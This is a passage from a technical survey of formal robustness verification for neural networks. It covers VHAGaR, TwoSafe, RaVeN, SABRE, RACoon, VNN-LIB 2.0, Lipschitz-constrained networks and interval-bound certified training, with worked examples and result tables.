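VHAGaR also raises the lower bound with an attack. This attack searches for the image as well, whereas an ordinary attack is given one. It starts from up to 10,000 dataset images and random inputs with a wide range of confidences. Gradient steps then increase the network's confidence in each input while trying to keep its perturbed version in the wrong class. The best result becomes a lower bound, and the solver can drop every branch that cannot exceed it.

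The successful inputs also give the solver hints. If more than 95% of them put a neuron in the same state, the solver starts with the neuron in that state. A bad hint can waste time but doesn't affect soundness.

### Turning a 2 into a 3

In one experiment, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen asked how confident an MNIST network must be that an image shows a 2 before blackening a 3-by-3 square at the centre can no longer make the network classify it as a 3. VHAGaR found the exact threshold within the three-hour limit. The same mixed-integer program without the dependencies and the attack left a gap of 10.1 between its bounds, and Marabou's gap was 86.6. Methods that only test sampled inputs gave a lower bound of about a third of the true threshold.

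The confidence threshold depends heavily on the original and target digits. For a network with 550 neurons, adding a 5-by-5 black square to an image classified as a 5 cannot change the classification to a 4 if the network's confidence exceeds 2. Ruling out a change to a 0 requires a confidence above 13.

For the same network, these are the average bounds over all pairs of digits, as percentages of the highest confidence that any input can reach:

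| Change to the image | Lower bound | Upper bound | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 black square | 9% | 9% | 0.9 |
| 9 × 9 black square | 36% | 36% | 1.2 |
| All pixels brighter by up to 0.1 | 15% | 22% | 180 |
| Any change within L∞ distance 0.05 | 23% | 44% | 180 |
| Any change within L∞ distance 0.1 | 49% | 59% | 166 |
| Rotation by 1° | 71% | 74% | 1.4 |
| Shift by 1 to 3 pixels in each direction | 93% | 93% | 3.8 |

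Black squares are quick to verify because most pixels stay the same, which gives VHAGaR many dependencies, whereas an L∞ change can alter every pixel independently. Network size is also a poor predictor of verification time. On a network with 2,077 neurons, VHAGaR narrowed the threshold for an L∞ distance of 0.05 to 25% in about five minutes.

Developers can also use the thresholds to find weak spots. For inputs that the network classifies as a 0, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen divided the image into 4-by-4 squares and computed a threshold for arbitrary changes to each square. The network was most vulnerable near the centre, where the digit is, but changes to the background could also cause misclassification.

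### Comparison with other methods

Across all experiments, on networks with 20 to 2,077 neurons, the gap between VHAGaR's bounds averaged 1.9 percentage points, compared with 154.7 for Marabou. VHAGaR was also 130.6 times as fast as Marabou.

In every experiment that Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen list, Marabou's average upper bound was at least 114% of the maximum confidence. No input can exceed 100%, so an upper bound above that proves nothing. Replacing those values with 100% would leave Marabou with a gap of less than 100 points, still far larger than VHAGaR's. Marabou also checks only whether a given threshold holds, so Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen had to run it repeatedly in a binary search. Many of its runs reached the three-hour limit, so the speed ratio would change with a different limit.

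Six experiments on two networks tested VHAGaR's parts separately. The full version was 78.6 times as fast as the plain mixed-integer program, but only 1.7 times as fast as a version with the dependencies and no attack. Given three hours, the versions with and without the attack reached the same bounds. The dependencies therefore account for most of the speed-up, while the attack mainly provides a useful lower bound early on.

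Most image classifiers are much larger than these networks, but the 2024 verifier by Athavale and colleagues, which uses two copies of the network and a softmax function, had been limited to even smaller ones. They noted in 2026 that it had handled at most 15 ReLU neurons.

### The objection about meaningless inputs

VHAGaR's thresholds may be higher than images of actual digits need, because they also cover meaningless noise. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen reply that meaningful images generally have no formal description, that earlier precise definitions also cover every input, and that the full input space contains every meaningful image. This is a good defence of soundness, because a threshold that protects every input also protects every real digit, but it doesn't show that the threshold is close to the one that real digits need.

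The paper's sampling results give some idea of the difference. Among 70,000 dataset images, the most confident one that the 3-by-3 black square flipped had about 1% of the maximum confidence. The threshold over all inputs is 9%, so the threshold for realistic digits lies between 1% and 9%. For shifts of 1 to 3 pixels, the corresponding range is 19% to 93%. These ranges are wide because the dataset may not contain the worst realistic image and the full input space includes many unrealistic ones.

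Shifts probably have such high thresholds because of inputs that look like noise. Moving a handwritten digit by one pixel leaves most of the image unchanged, but the same shift in a checkerboard of single black and white pixels turns almost every black pixel white and vice versa. VHAGaR's threshold has to hold for such images too, even though no one would send them to a digit classifier.

The high thresholds for rotation may have another cause, the rotation formula printed in the paper. At an angle of zero, it swaps the image's rows and columns instead of leaving them in place. If the program uses the same formula, its "1° rotation" is close to a mirror image, a much larger change than the name suggests.

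Later work still requires a choice between verifying all inputs and verifying a selected set. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* says that designers ideally want to know about all "relevant" balls, and its verifier, BaVerLy, verifies a selected set.

### When a threshold is too high to be useful

A threshold above the network's maximum confidence gives a true but empty guarantee, because no input reaches that threshold. For example, if an attacker can change every pixel to any value, then every input can be flipped, and the smallest safe threshold is just above the maximum.

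A threshold can also be higher than the network's confidence in any real image, even if the network can reach it on other inputs. On the 550-neuron network, the highest confidence for an image in the dataset averages 30% of the maximum. The 9% threshold for the 3-by-3 black square may therefore cover some real images, while the 36% threshold for the larger square typically covers none. For an L∞ distance of 0.05, the threshold is between 23% and 44%, so it may or may not cover any. For a distance of 0.1, the threshold is at least 49%, which is too high.

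Across all the experiments, VHAGaR's upper bound averaged 0.9 times the highest confidence in the dataset, or 0.69 times when rotations and shifts are excluded. A ratio below 1 means at least one image could be above the threshold, but it doesn't imply that many images are. Developers would learn more from the share of test images above the threshold, which Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen don't report.

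Adversarial training can help. On an adversarially trained network with 100 neurons, the threshold for an L∞ distance of 0.05 was 58% of the maximum, and the most confident dataset images reached 73%.

Softmax confidence makes empty guarantees harder to notice, and a percentage that no input reaches on one network can be far too low on another. On that 100-neuron network, the largest possible gap between the top two scores averages only 3.3, which corresponds to a softmax confidence of at most 96.4%, so a proof of robustness above 99% would cover no inputs for a typical class. On the 2,077-neuron network, the largest gap averages 147. The threshold for an L∞ distance of 0.05 is a quarter of that, and 32-bit arithmetic already rounds the corresponding softmax confidence to exactly 100%.

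The simplest safeguard is to check that some input reaches the threshold. Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, do this for networks made of logic gates instead of ordinary neurons. Each class's score is the number of its output gates that are on, and the confidence is the winning class's share of the total. Because the gates work on 0s and 1s, a solver for Boolean formulas can handle both copies of the network. They use binary search to find the smallest safe threshold to within 0.05. When they tested whether changing a person's gender or ethnicity could change the prediction, they confirmed that at least one input reached each threshold they found. Their networks had three layers of 50 to 300 gates, and the datasets had 7 to 16 features.

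In 2026, Athavale and colleagues used a quicker check that tests only the centres of the regions their verifier examines. It found sufficiently confident inputs for every benchmark except ACAS Xu. They included the ACAS Xu proofs but acknowledged that the network may never reach the required confidence on the chosen inputs, in which case those proofs guarantee nothing.

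## TwoSafe and SABRE: bounding the difference between two runs

VHAGaR proves global robustness by searching over two full copies of a network, one for each input. A network with n ReLU neurons has up to 2^n activation patterns, so two copies have up to 2^(2n) combinations. For an ACAS Xu network with 300 neurons, the second copy raises the maximum from about 10^90 to about 10^180.

A verifier that bounds each copy separately also loses the most useful fact about the two runs, that their inputs are close together. The network f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) shows how much this matters. Suppose x1 and x2 both lie between 0 and 1, each can change by at most 0.1 between the two runs, and we want to bound the change in the output.

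Interval arithmetic bounds the output of each run between 0 and 3. One run could then output 3 and the other 0, so the bound on the change is 3. Tighter bounds on each run help only a little, because the true range is 0 to 2 and even exact separate bounds would allow a change of 2.

Bounding the changes directly works much better. Let Δ1 and Δ2 be the changes in x1 and x2. Then x1 + x2 changes by Δ1 + Δ2 and x1 − x2 changes by Δ1 − Δ2, each of which is at most 0.2. A ReLU never increases a difference, so the output changes by at most 0.4.

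The true maximum is 0.2. On this domain, f is the larger of 2·x1 and x1 + x2, and neither formula can change by more than 0.2. The limit of 0.4 is too high because x1 + x2 changes by 0.2 only if both inputs move in the same direction, while x1 − x2 changes by 0.2 only if they move in opposite directions.

### Tracking the difference layer by layer

Banerjee, Xu and Singh, in *Input-Relational Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2024), turned this idea into a verifier called RaVeN. It first bounds each run with an ordinary method. Then it goes through the network again and bounds how much each neuron's value can differ between the runs. The rule for a ReLU depends on the neuron's state:

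- If the neuron is inactive in both runs, the difference after the ReLU is 0.
- If it is active in both, the difference stays the same.
- If it is active in only one, the difference is that run's value, with a plus or minus sign.
- If its state is uncertain, RaVeN uses linear bounds.

For uncertain neurons, suppose the difference before the ReLU is Δ, which lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. The difference after the ReLU then lies between

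l(u − Δ)/(u − l) and u(Δ − l)/(u − l)

In the two-input network, x1 − x2 can change by anything from −0.2 to 0.2, so the upper bound for the second neuron is Δ/2 + 0.1, with Δ = Δ1 − Δ2. The change in the output is therefore at most

(Δ1 + Δ2) + (Δ1 − Δ2)/2 + 0.1 = 1.5·Δ1 + 0.5·Δ2 + 0.1

The largest value of this formula is 0.3, which is better than 0.4 because the formula accounts for which way each input moves. The bounds on an uncertain neuron depend only on how far apart the runs are, so they can stay narrow on a large domain, where the ordinary bounds on each run become very loose.

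### The three zonotopes in TwoSafe

In June 2026, Athavale and colleagues presented TwoSafe, which tracks the differences between two runs with zonotopes, shapes built from a centre and scaled directions. For example, an input between 0 and 1 can be written as 0.5 + 0.5a, where a is any number from −1 to 1. A linear layer maps one zonotope exactly to another. An unstable ReLU needs an approximation, so the verifier adds a new variable, like a, for the error.

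On the two-input network, the unstable neuron's value z ranges from −1 to 1, and ReLU(z) differs from 0.5z + 0.25 by at most 0.25. This approximation gives an upper limit of 2.5 on the output, the same as linear bounds. Athavale and colleagues get 3 in their own example because they allow an error of 0.5, twice as much as necessary.

TwoSafe uses one zonotope for each run and another for the difference between them. All three have to start from the right set of input pairs. For a single input between 0 and 1 that can change by up to 0.1, the formulas are

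x = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05b

x′ = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05c

x − x′ = 0.05b − 0.05c

The shared number a moves both inputs across the domain together, while b and c move them apart. These formulas produce exactly the pairs of inputs between 0 and 1 that differ by at most 0.1. Athavale and colleagues proved this in Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

Simpler formulas for x and x′ fail. If both inputs have the same formula, they are always equal, so the verifier misses nearly every pair. If their formulas have nothing in common, the inputs can differ by as much as 1. Adding an extra term only to x′ lets it range from −0.1 to 1.1, which extends outside the domain.

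TwoSafe passes the three zonotopes through the network together. In a linear layer, the constants cancel and the weights multiply the difference. At a ReLU, TwoSafe uses the difference that has built up so far. If both runs receive the same input in Athavale and colleagues' example, subtracting the separate zonotopes after the unstable neuron leaves a possible difference of −1 to 1, because each run has its own approximation error. The difference zonotope correctly gives 0.

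### Checking confidence with a score gap

The properties TwoSafe proves apply only above a confidence threshold, since no useful classifier is globally robust near its decision boundaries. Confidence here means softmax probability, which involves exponentials, but a simple consequence is linear. If the winning class has a probability above τ, its score must lead every other score by more than

ln(τ/(1 − τ))

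This gap is about 0.4 for a threshold of 0.6, ln 9 (about 2.2) for 0.9, and about 4.6 for 0.99.

For every ordered pair of different classes, TwoSafe uses a linear program to check whether one class could win the first run and the other the second, each with the required gap. With five classes there are 20 checks. If none of these outcomes is possible, the property holds.

A large enough gap doesn't guarantee high confidence when there are more than two classes. With five classes, a lead of ln 9 over each of the other four gives a confidence of only 69%. TwoSafe therefore also checks some pairs below the threshold. These extra pairs can make a proof fail, but any proof that succeeds is still valid. The earlier 2024 verifier used a coarser approximation of softmax, whose error reached 0.40 with five classes, and it often reported spurious counterexamples.

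### Splitting the domain without losing pairs

When the bounds are too loose, TwoSafe has to split the problem. To check a claim about single runs, a verifier can cut the domain in two and check each half. Doing the same for pairs is unsound because it misses pairs with one input in each half. For example, a verifier that cuts the range from 0 to 1 at 0.5 never checks the pair 0.46 and 0.54. If the decision boundary were at 0.5, every violation would be such a pair, and the verifier would wrongly report the property as proved.

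TwoSafe splits the range of a, b or c instead. If it splits a at 0, both inputs lie between 0 and 0.55 in the part where a is between −1 and 0, and between 0.45 and 1 in the part where a is between 0 and 1. These input ranges overlap by 0.1, the maximum distance allowed between the inputs. Every allowed pair falls into at least one part, and some, such as 0.46 and 0.54, fall into both.

### What TwoSafe proved

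Athavale and colleagues tested TwoSafe on networks with up to 500 ReLU neurons, compared with 15 for the 2024 verifier, and allowed two hours per proof. The largest network recognises activities such as walking and standing from 561 sensor readings. Another classifies particles at CERN from 16 measurements.

They tested both the asymmetric property, which requires confidence in only one of the two inputs, and the symmetric one, which requires it in both. These are some of the results:

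| Network | ReLU neurons | ε | Confidence | Asymmetric | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particles | 80 | 0.001 | 0.8 | timed out | proved, 58 s |
| Particles | 80 | 0.001 | 0.9 | proved, 0.7 s | proved, 38 s |
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 0.001 | 0.6 | timed out | proved, 6,914 s |
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 0.001 | 0.7 | proved, 6,742 s | proved, 6,355 s |
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 0.001 | 0.99 | proved, 182 s | proved, 146 s |
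| Activities | 500 | 0.001 | 0.6 | proved, 1.4 s | proved, 11 s |
| Activities | 500 | 0.01 | 0.6 | out of memory | violated, 11 s |
| Activities | 500 | 0.01 | 0.9 | timed out | proved, 11 s |
| Activities | 500 | 0.01 | 0.99 | proved, 2.5 s | proved, 7 s |

The activity network was much easier to verify than ACAS Xu, even though it has more neurons and over a hundred times as many inputs. None of the successful proofs for the activity network needed any splitting, while the symmetric ACAS Xu proof at 0.6 took 168,798 splits. The activity network's developers trained it with a penalty on large weights, which makes verification easier, and ACAS Xu has six hidden layers through which errors can build up.

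The activity proofs cover the network's whole input space. Each sensor reading ranges from −1 to 1, so an ε of 0.01 is 0.5% of that range. The ACAS Xu proofs cover only a small part of the operating range, a box that allows any direction and heading but only narrow ranges of distance and speed. The box's limits appear to match those of properties 1 and 2, which concern a distant, much slower intruder.

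A proof of the asymmetric property also proves the symmetric one at the same or any higher threshold, so the 0.7-second asymmetric proof for the particle network made the 38-second symmetric proof unnecessary. Conversely, the symmetric counterexample for the activity network at 0.6 also violates the asymmetric property, although TwoSafe ran out of memory when checking that property directly.

Higher thresholds usually make proofs faster because they exclude more inputs. On ACAS Xu, where Athavale and colleagues found no sufficiently confident input, a high threshold may exclude every input, and the guarantee would then cover none. At a threshold of 0.99, the winning score would have to exceed every other score by at least 4.6. The drop from 6,742 to 182 seconds could therefore mean that few or no inputs in the box meet the threshold.

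### Splitting on the sign of a difference

*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda and colleagues, August 2026) presents the verifier SABRE. The paper uses the older definition of global robustness, which limits the change in a score to δ. SABRE starts with RaVeN's bounds and splits the problem if they are too loose.

Ordinary branch and bound splits on whether a neuron is active in one run. SABRE splits on whether the neuron's value before the ReLU is higher in one run or the other, which is the sign of the difference Δ. On the two-input network, where RaVeN's linear bounds limit the output's rise from x′ to x to 0.3, one such split on x1 − x2 is enough to find the true maximum:

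- If Δ1 − Δ2 is at least 0, the second neuron's output rises by at most Δ1 − Δ2. The network's output then rises by at most (Δ1 + Δ2) + (Δ1 − Δ2) = 2·Δ1, which is at most 0.2.
- If Δ1 − Δ2 is at most 0, the second neuron's output cannot rise. The network's output then rises by at most Δ1 + Δ2, which is also at most 0.2.

The same limit applies when the output falls, because swapping the two runs turns a fall into a rise.

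Fixing the sign of the difference doesn't make the ReLU linear. If a neuron's value is 0.2 higher in one run, the difference after the ReLU can still be anything from 0 to 0.2, depending on whether the neuron is active in each run. SABRE is sound, but it is incomplete because it can split on every sign without reaching an answer. Splitting on the state of every neuron in both runs would eventually settle the question.

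Fukuda and colleagues tested SABRE on 817 problems. They compared it with two versions of branch and bound that split on single neurons, one of which takes differences into account when choosing the neuron. All three methods ran only on problems that RaVeN had failed to solve:

| Networks | Problems | Solved by RaVeN | Added by SABRE | Added by splitting single neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 230 | 42 | 67 | 9 to 12 |
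| MNIST, fully connected | 156 | 31 | 54 | 23 to 27 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 156 | 23 | 27 | 6 to 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 158 | 10 | 23 | 28 to 31 |
| Traffic signs | 117 | 9 | 33 | 23 to 24 |
| Total | 817 | 115 | 204 | 93 to 98 |

Even with SABRE, 498 problems remained unsolved within time limits of seven minutes to two hours. Much of SABRE's success depends on choosing the right difference to split. It estimates how much each possible split would tighten the final bound, which takes almost no extra computation. A version that chose splits at random added only 116 solved problems.

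Splitting single neurons did better than SABRE only on CIFAR-10, and there the result depended on ε. At 1/256, SABRE added five problems and each single-neuron version added 16. At 3/256, SABRE added eight and the others added four each. Fukuda and colleagues explain that splitting on a sign removes little error when the differences are small. They also found that the CIFAR-10 network had many more unstable neurons than the other image networks, so each split brought only a small local improvement. A verifier could use both kinds of split, but it would need a rule for switching between them, which they leave to future work.

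The image results cover much less than the term "global robustness" suggests, because each domain is a box around one seed image in which no pixel differs from the seed by more than 12/256, or about 0.047. That limit is less than half the radius of the balls that verifiers certified on the MNIST network Grad-NN. The proofs cover every pair of nearby images within each box, unlike an ordinary local certificate, but nothing outside it. The ACAS Xu domains are larger because they come from the original properties.

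Another experiment shows what happens when more of the input can change. Fukuda and colleagues perturbed a random share of the input dimensions in 45 problems for each setting:

| Share of inputs perturbed | Unstable neurons, out of 2,068 in both copies | Solved by SABRE | Solved by splitting single neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| One eighth | 17 | 41 | 39 to 40 |
| One quarter | 36 | 40 | 28 |
| One half | 83 | 35 | 18 to 20 |
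| All | 406 | 24 | 15 to 17 |

Letting all the inputs change instead of half of them increased the number of unstable neurons almost fivefold. SABRE still performed best, but it solved only about half the problems when all the inputs could change.

### One perturbation for many images

Difference tracking can also compare more than two runs. In *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations*, Xu and Singh (2024) describe a universal adversarial perturbation as a single change that is likely to fool a network on inputs from its usual data. They argue that this attack is often more realistic than computing a separate change for every input, which an attacker may not have time to do. To verify robustness to it, researchers take k images and ask how many the network is guaranteed to still classify correctly when the attacker adds the same change to all of them.

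Separate certificates give a valid but conservative answer. Suresh, Banerjee and Singh, in *Relational Verification Leaps Forward with RABBit* (2024), point out that two images can each have an adversarial perturbation even if no single perturbation works on both. In that case, a verifier that treats the runs separately can never rule out a perturbation that works on both.

Banerjee and colleagues give a small example. The network takes an input with two coordinates, i1 and i2, and computes ReLU(i1 − i2) − ReLU(i2 − 2·i1). The correct output is positive or zero for the input (14, 11), and negative or zero for (11, 14). The attacker can change each coordinate by up to 6. Adding (−6, 6) makes the network misclassify (14, 11), and adding (6, 0) makes it misclassify (11, 14).

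No single change (d1, d2) can make the network misclassify both inputs. It can misclassify (14, 11) only if d2 − 2·d1 is more than 17, and (11, 14) only if d1 − d2 is more than 3. Adding these two conditions gives −d1 > 20, which is impossible because d1 is at least −6.

A verifier must prove that the larger of the two classification margins is never negative. Analyzing the runs separately gives lower bounds of −13.25 and −31.44 on the two margins. Linking the runs only at their inputs and outputs gives a lower bound of −5.306 on the larger margin, and linking them at every layer gives −1.564. Adding RaVeN's bounds on the differences between the runs raises the lower bound to 0, which completes the proof.

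A later verifier, RACoon, combines the linear bounds of several runs in much the same way as adding the two conditions above. It searches for weights that make the combined bound as high as possible. If a weighted average of the margins is never negative, at least one margin is always positive or zero. *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* (2024) reports these average proven accuracies for MNIST networks under a shared perturbation:

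| Training | ε | Runs verified separately | Linked at inputs and outputs | RACoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.08 | 38.5% | 48.0% | 54.0% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.10 | 70.5% | 72.0% | 77.0% |
| To suit interval bounds | 0.13 | 74.5% | 75.0% | 89.0% |
| DiffAI, another certified training method | 0.13 | 56.0% | 61.0% | 68.0% |

RACoon took an average of two to five seconds. These figures apply only when the attacker has to use one change for all the images. If the attacker can tailor the change to each image, the figures do not show that a network is more robust than separate certificates suggest.

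RACoon does not split, so Suresh and colleagues added branch and bound in their verifier RABBit. An exact approach would need a 0-or-1 variable for every ReLU in every run. For 1,000 ReLUs and 20 images, that is 20,000 variables, and solving time can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

Splitting several runs together also uses up subproblems quickly. If a verifier has time for 10,000 subproblems and splits two runs jointly, it can consider only about 100 cases per run, since every case of one run combines with every case of the other. Splitting the runs separately allows 5,000 cases for each but loses some of the information that links them. RABBit does both and combines the resulting bounds in a final optimisation problem.

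Xu and Singh use the weaker attacker to make training less restrictive. For each image, their method penalises mistakes near perturbations that fool the network on other images in the same training batch. It ignores the perturbation designed for the image itself, because a change that fools the network on only one image is not universal. In one comparison, their method reached a certified accuracy of 35.62% against universal perturbations, compared with 1.51% for an earlier method that trained on universal attacks.

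### Describing two runs in a standard format

Until 2026, VNN-LIB, the standard file format for verification problems, could describe only one network with one input and one output. Researchers who wanted to compare two runs had to merge two copies of the network into one file. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) objects that verifiers cannot share bounds between the copies when the file doesn't identify them as copies, and that the merged network is not the one that engineers deploy.

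The new version lets a problem declare several networks and mark one as equal to another. For the two-input example, a file could ask for a counterexample like this:

1. Declare a network f with inputs x1 and x2 and output y.
2. Declare a network g that is equal to f, with inputs x1′ and x2′ and output y′.
3. Require all four inputs to lie between 0 and 1, and each input to f to be within 0.1 of the matching input to g.
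4. Require y − y′ to be more than 0.2.

If no inputs meet all these conditions, the output never changes by more than 0.2. The equality declaration lets a verifier reuse facts about f when it analyses g. Another declaration covers networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining.

The format has no exponential function, so it cannot express a softmax threshold directly, but it can express the score gap that TwoSafe uses, because that is a linear condition. Roy and colleagues also require each file to specify the type of numbers it uses. Choosing "real" explicitly permits a verifier to ignore rounding.

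According to Ladner and colleagues, every benchmark in the regular track of VNN-COMP 2026 came with a version in the new VNN-LIB 2.0 format, and some in the extended track used only that format. Most verifiers could read most of these files and used the old format when a file contained a construct they did not support. The organisers plan to move entirely to VNN-LIB 2.0 in 2027.

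## Networks trained to be certifiable

The verifiers described so far mostly work on a finished network, however many unstable neurons it has. Developers can also train a network so that quickly computed bounds are tight enough to certify it. They either limit how fast the outputs can change anywhere in the input space, or compute interval bounds during training and penalise the network when those bounds don't rule out a mistake. Both approaches usually reduce accuracy.

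### Certifying an input in one run

A function f is K-Lipschitz if, for all inputs x and x′,

‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ K·‖x′ − x‖

If a network's output never changes more than K times as fast as its input, K is a Lipschitz constant of the network.

Suppose class A wins at input x, and let g(x) be its score minus the score of class B. If K limits how fast this gap can change, then for every x′ within ε of x,

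g(x′) ≥ g(x) − K·ε

So if g(x) is more than K·ε, the gap stays positive throughout the ball and B cannot overtake A. If the same holds for every other class, the whole ball is certified. If K instead limits the L2 change in the whole list of scores, one score can fall while another rises, so the gap can change √2 times as fast and the certified radius is g(x)/(√2·K). Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) present this formula as the central result of their tutorial on the subject, *Lipschitz Thinking*.

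Developers compute K once. Certifying a new input then takes one run of the network and a comparison, with no search over activation patterns. Because K holds over the entire input space, K·ε is also a confidence threshold like VHAGaR's, although it may be far higher than necessary.

A large gap does not guarantee a large certified radius if K is unknown. Brau and colleagues compared two networks on a CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary classifier, ResNet-56, had a gap of 10.2 that fell to zero within an L2 distance of about 0.07. A network with a limited Lipschitz constant had a certified radius of about 0.24.

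### What a loose constant costs

The simplest way to find a valid K is to multiply the constants of the individual layers. Each layer stretches the difference between two inputs by at most a factor of its constant, and a ReLU never stretches it.

In the network f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), each layer can double an L∞ change, so multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives a bound of 4. The network's true constant is 2, because it computes 2·x1, x1 + x2, x1 − x2 or 0, depending on which neurons are active, and none of these can change by more than twice the L∞ change in the input.

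A loose constant shrinks the certified radius. Suppose f is the score of class A, and class B has a constant score of 1. At the input (0.9, 0.5), f is 1.8, so A leads by 0.8. The true constant, 2, gives a certified radius of 0.8/2 = 0.4, which is exactly the distance to the nearest tie, at (0.5, 0.5). The layer-by-layer constant, 4, gives a radius of only 0.8/4 = 0.2, so a ball with ε = 0.3 is not certified even though it is safe. The looseness multiplies with depth. If ten blocks of layers each doubled the constant unnecessarily, the certified radius would be 1,024 times too small.

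In L2 distance, the same multiplication gives the exact constant for this network. The first layer stretches every change by a factor of √2, and the second stretches a change by at most √2. Because the first layer stretches all directions equally, some change in the input reaches the second layer in the direction that layer stretches most, so the product, 2, is the true L2 constant. Matrices that preserve all lengths are called orthogonal. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, note that the layer-by-layer bound can be very loose in general but is tight when all the weight matrices are orthogonal or nearly so. Most work on Lipschitz networks therefore uses L2 distance and tries to keep the weights close to orthogonal.

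### Networks that can abstain

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, built the certificate into the network as an extra class. If class j wins, the score of the extra class is the largest value, over all other classes i, of

score of i + (K_i + K_j)·ε

where K_i and K_j limit how fast the two scores can change. This is how high a rival could get, relative to j, if j fell as fast as possible and the rival rose as fast as possible. If the extra class has the highest score, the network abstains. Otherwise it predicts j, and the ball around the input is certified.

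In the example above, class B has a constant score, so its K is 0. At (0.9, 0.5) with ε = 0.3, the extra class scores 1 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.6 under the true constant, so class A wins with 1.8. Under the layer-by-layer constant, the extra class scores 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, so the network abstains.

Leino and colleagues define a network as globally robust if, for every pair of inputs within ε of each other, it predicts the same class for both or abstains on at least one. A useful classifier can satisfy this definition because it can abstain near its decision boundaries. The definition resembles the symmetric property that TwoSafe proves, with abstention in place of low confidence.

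A network that certifies balls of radius ε/2 is globally robust at ε. Suppose it predicts a class for each of two inputs at most ε apart. Their midpoint is within ε/2 of both, so it must have the same class as each, and the two predictions must agree.

A network that always abstains is also globally robust, so training has to discourage abstention. Leino and colleagues do this with an ordinary classification loss. No training image is labeled with the extra class, so the loss is low only if the network classifies an image correctly by a large enough margin to certify it. Since K is part of the extra class's score, training also reduces K wherever steepness isn't needed for accuracy.

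A single constant for the whole input space has to allow for the steepest part of the network, even if that part is far from any real image. A local constant, computed separately for each ball, can be much smaller. Even so, Leino and colleagues prove that if local constants certify a network on a finite set of inputs, some other classifier makes the same predictions on those inputs and can be certified on all of them with a single global constant. Such a classifier exists because certified inputs of different classes are always more than 2ε apart, so one can construct a function whose score rises at a steady rate with distance from the boundary between them. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find such a classifier, or that the layer-by-layer product will be close to its true constant.

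In 2021, this method reached a certified accuracy of 63% on MNIST at an L2 distance of 1.58, several percentage points above earlier methods. A change of that size, spread evenly over all 784 pixels, alters each by about 0.056.

### Lipschitz networks in 2025 and 2026

Brau and colleagues divide the later methods by where they limit the Lipschitz constant. Some add a penalty to the loss that makes each weight matrix approximately orthogonal. Most compute each weight matrix from unrestricted parameters, using a formula that guarantees a constant of at most 1. More recent methods start with orthogonal matrices and change the training step so that the matrices stay orthogonal.

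LipNeXt belongs to this last group. It also replaces convolutions, which combine neighbouring pixels using learned weights, with a shift that moves some of the features one pixel over. Hu and colleagues prove that, for a single channel and an image whose edges wrap around, shifts with or without a change of sign are the only convolutions that preserve all distances. LipNeXt takes the absolute value of some of the features instead of applying ReLU. These choices reduce computation enough to make training with one or two billion parameters practical.

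Hu and colleagues report these results for it and for BRONet, a leading Lipschitz network from 2025. "Extra images" are images made by an image generator and added to the training data.

| Data | Network | Parameters | Extra images | Accuracy | Certified at L2 36/255 | Certified at L2 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 42.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 64 million | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 45.9% |
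| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 54.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3% | 40.7% | – |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0% | 41.2% | – |

An L2 distance of 36/255, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by only about two-thirds of a brightness step. Hu and colleagues also trained networks for a distance of 1 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The networks' certified accuracy was 22.4%, compared with 14.2% for an earlier Lipschitz network.

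Enlarging a network helps its accuracy more than its certification. Without extra training images, making LipNeXt four times as large lowered its certified accuracy at 108/255. On ImageNet, LipNeXt has about 23 times as many parameters as BRONet but certifies only half a percentage point more images at 36/255, although BRONet was trained on extra images. More training data raises certified accuracy reliably but slowly. Brau and colleagues cite an estimate that doubling the training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

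Transformers don't fit this approach well because standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. Attention multiplies quantities that each depend on the input, so its output can change faster and faster as the input grows. Researchers have designed replacements with a finite constant, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

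### Training with interval bounds

For L∞ balls, the most successful methods train on interval bounds. The verifier propagates a ball around each training image through the network and gets a range for each class's score. The training loss then uses the worst combination of scores, with the right class at its lower limit and the other classes at their upper limits. If the right class scores between 2 and 5 in the ball and a wrong class scores between 1 and 3, the loss is computed from scores of 2 and 3, as if the network had misclassified the image.

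*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives the rule for the width of these ranges. A layer with weights W turns input half-widths r into output half-widths |W|·r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. On the two-input network, a ball where both neurons are active has half-widths of ε at the input, 2ε at the neurons and 4ε at the output, the same factor of 4 as the L∞ constant. If the second neuron is inactive throughout the ball, its range has no width and the output's half-width is only 2ε. Training can therefore tighten the bounds by shrinking weights or making neurons inactive, but both restrict what the network can compute.

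The loss is hard to minimise from the start because the ranges in an untrained network are very wide. Early interval training, introduced in 2018, therefore began with ordinary training and increased ε gradually over hundreds of passes through the data. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe the main successors:

- CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the hidden layers and tighter linear bounds for the final scores.
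- SABR runs an attack on each image and propagates only a small box around the adversarial input it finds.
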